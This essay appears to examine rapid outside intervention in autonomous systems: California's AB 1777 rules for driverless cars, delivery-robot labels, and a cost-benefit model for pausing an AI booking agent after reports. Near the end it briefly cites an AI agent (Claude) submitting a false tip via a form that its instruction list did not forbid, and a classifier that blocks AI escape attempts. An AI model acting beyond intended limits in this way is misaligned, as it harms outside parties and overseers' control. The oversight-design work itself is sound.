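Outsiders can already intervene much faster when the agent is a car. A 2024 California law, AB 1777, gives emergency officials several ways to reach or control fully driverless cars. Its main duties took effect on 1 July 2026, and rules from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) add detail.

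| Route | Who can use it | What the company must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated phone line | Emergency officials | A person who answers within 30 seconds |
| Two-way voice link in the car | Emergency officials nearby | Contact with a remote worker |
| Manual override | Police and firefighters | Access to the controls, and training |
| Order to leave or avoid an area | Emergency officials | An instruction to its cars within two minutes |

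An official must be able to reach someone who can immobilise, move or direct a driverless car, as Khorrami Martinez (2026) explains in *California AB 1777*. An override also lets police and firefighters stop or move the car themselves.

An order to leave an area (legally, an "emergency geofencing message") covers a whole fleet. Cars inside the area must leave and others must stay out, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The official decides how long the order lasts and can extend it, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, so a car stuck in traffic may take longer to leave.

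These rules shorten almost every part of the delay. A firefighter whose engine is stuck behind a car has already noticed the problem, and because there is a phone line, they know whom to call. They also don't have to prove the car is faulty, because an emergency is reason enough to clear the street.

Companies that don't comply risk their permits. The DMV can't renew a permit or approve an expansion of where and how the cars operate unless the company certifies that it meets these duties, under the law as reproduced by Counsel Stack. The DMV may also restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars ignore an order to leave. Companies must send the DMV details of incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if the DMV marks the case for priority review, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. Federal vehicle regulation might override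 the state's requirement for a voice link, according to Inside Global Tech.

The events that led to the rules are better documented than how the rules have worked. Robotaxis had stalled in busy intersections and obstructed emergency vehicles, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Robotaxis Can't Run from the Law* (2026). In Nashville, where California's rules don't apply, a police officer moved a Waymo car that was blocking traffic, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*.

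These cases show a need for quick access, but not that the new duties provide it. Companies now have to report when their driverless cars become immobilised, but to judge the rules, the DMV would also need to know how long officials waited for an answer, how long the street stayed blocked, and how often an official stopped a car unnecessarily.

The public can't use the phone line, according to CalMatters's summary of the bill. If a driverless car blocks your driveway, you can contact the company's ordinary customer service or ask the police to step in, which puts another person between you and the company. The restriction also helps make such short deadlines practical, because emergency officials are relatively few, the company can verify who they are, and their employers can discipline anyone who misuses the line.

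### Labels on delivery robots

Several American states, including Virginia, Florida and Washington, require each delivery robot to display its company's name and contact details along with its own identification number. Anyone who can read the label can report the robot, and the company can use the number to identify which machine to check.

A label helps people find whom to contact but doesn't ensure a quick answer. "Contact details" could mean an email address, which is adequate for reporting a scratched car but too slow for a wheelchair user stuck behind a stalled robot on a narrow pavement. Small print also doesn't help a blind pedestrian or someone who is on the ground while the robot drives away.

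Other ways to report make up for some of these weaknesses. Some robots have a microphone and speaker, so a remote worker can talk to people nearby, but only if the worker is listening and the robot is still there. People can call a city's general complaints line even if the robot has no label, and the line can collect reports about several companies, but the person who answers usually can't move a robot.

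A better design would combine the public label with a driverless car's guaranteed answer. The label would show a phone number in large type and Braille, and the company would have to answer within a minute. The person answering could safely move a robot blocking the pavement without first deciding whether the caller was right about the cause, and leave disputes about injuries or damage for later.

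### When one report should pause an agent

An operator may have to decide whether to pause an agent before anyone can check the report. It should pause if

probability of failure × harm avoided by pausing > cost of pausing.

Suppose a report has a 5 percent chance of being right and, if it is, pausing the booking agent now would avoid $20,000 of harm. The expected benefit of pausing is 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000. If pausing the agent while somebody checks the report costs $500, the operator should pause it, even though the report is probably wrong. With these figures, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the report is right exceeds $500 ÷ $20,000, or 2.5 percent.

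The $20,000 should include only harm that the operator can still prevent. If three-quarters of the harm has already happened by the time you reach the operator, pausing would prevent only $5,000 of it, and the expected benefit falls to $250. The agent should then keep running during the check. A slow reporting channel can therefore mean that pausing isn't worthwhile, even when the report is just as credible.

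Faster checks make it worthwhile for the operator to act on weaker reports. If the pause costs $50 a minute, a ten-minute check costs $500. Cutting the check to five minutes reduces the cost to $250 and lowers the break-even probability to 1.25 percent.

The cost of pausing includes harm to people who depend on the agent. If it is rebooking thousands of stranded travellers during a storm, the same ten minutes might cost $5,000, and stopping it would be justified only if the chance of failure were at least 25 percent. Stopping can also be dangerous. A driverless car that halts in an intersection may block an ambulance, so California has good reason to let officials move a car as well as immobilise it.

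Nobody will know these figures exactly when a report comes in. The operator also has an incentive to skew them in its own favour, because it bears the losses from a pause while outsiders suffer much of the harm if the agent keeps running. It should therefore agree on rough values in advance with an independent reviewer, who would then apply them.

Callers shouldn't set the values either. A caller who claimed that $10 million was at stake would need only a 0.005 percent chance of being right to justify a pause that costs $500. A better estimate would start from what the agent can do, such as how many bookings it could cancel in the next ten minutes.

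### Calls made to cause a pause

If a single call is enough to pause an agent, a competitor or a prankster can easily disrupt it. Suppose 100 people call on separate occasions and five are right. If each pause costs $500 and each correct call prevents $20,000 of harm, pausing every time costs $50,000 and prevents $100,000 of harm. If a competitor adds 100 invented calls, the cost rises to $100,000 and the net benefit falls to zero. Only 2.5 percent of calls are then right, which is the break-even rate.

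If there were even more fake calls, the company would do better to no longer pause the agent after just one call. But that change would also help an attacker who wanted a real fault to continue.

The company can protect itself from false reports by checking whether callers are connected to a cancelled booking. If you had confirmed your connection with a code sent to your phone, your call could pause the agent. Calls without that proof would go to a person first. A determined competitor could still make real bookings and lie about them, but each lie would take time and money.

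The company could also refuse to pause the agent again for an allegation it has just checked, unless there is new evidence. Otherwise one person could keep an agent out of service by calling every ten minutes. A second report from someone unconnected to the first caller should count as new evidence, because the first check may have missed the fault.

### Measures short of a full pause

The operator can often avoid most of the harm without stopping the whole agent. It can hold only the actions that are hard to reverse, pause the task in question, or send the case to a person while the agent continues.

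Suppose holding irreversible actions costs $100 and prevents 90 percent of the $20,000 harm. Sending the case to a person costs $20, but half the harm happens before that person decides. Pausing the caller's own case costs $5 and prevents only that caller's $1,000 loss. The table shows the expected benefit of each measure minus its cost.

| Measure | Report 0.5% likely to be right | 5% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
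| Pause the whole agent | −$400 | $500 | $9,500 |
| Hold irreversible actions | −$10 | $800 | $8,900 |
| Send the case to a person | $30 | $480 | $4,980 |
| Pause one task | $0 | $45 | $495 |

In this example, the operator should ask a person to look at a very weak report, hold irreversible actions for a moderately credible one, and stop the whole agent when the report is as likely to be right as wrong. Pausing one task is never the best choice here because the fault also threatens other customers. It would be the best choice if the mistake affected only the caller, and it causes little enough disruption to combine with a review by a person. Anthropic's classifier for escape attempts likewise blocks the action, ends the task, and alerts a human.

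Holding irreversible actions works only if the operator identifies them correctly. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, according to ABC News. Those instructions did not rule out submitting forms, so a hold based on the same list would have let the false tip through. A safer rule would be to hold any message or change that reaches someone outside the operator's systems, except for harmless actions such as a routine search.

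Operators can also add these checks before anyone reports a failure. Shi and DiFranzo recommend concentrating checks when an action is consequential and hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects people other than the user. They warn that asking for approval at every step leads people to approve without looking. Of the 63 public documents they examined, only six clearly showed where such checks took place, and two clearly described how to recover from a mistake.

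A pause also needs a rule for when it ends. The official who issues one of California's orders to avoid an area sets how long it lasts and can extend it. A pause on a booking agent could similarly expire after 30 minutes unless the reviewer renewed it, which would limit the damage from a malicious call. But if the reviewer was too busy to look, the agent would start cancelling seats again. For actions that nobody can reverse, the pause should last until somebody has checked.
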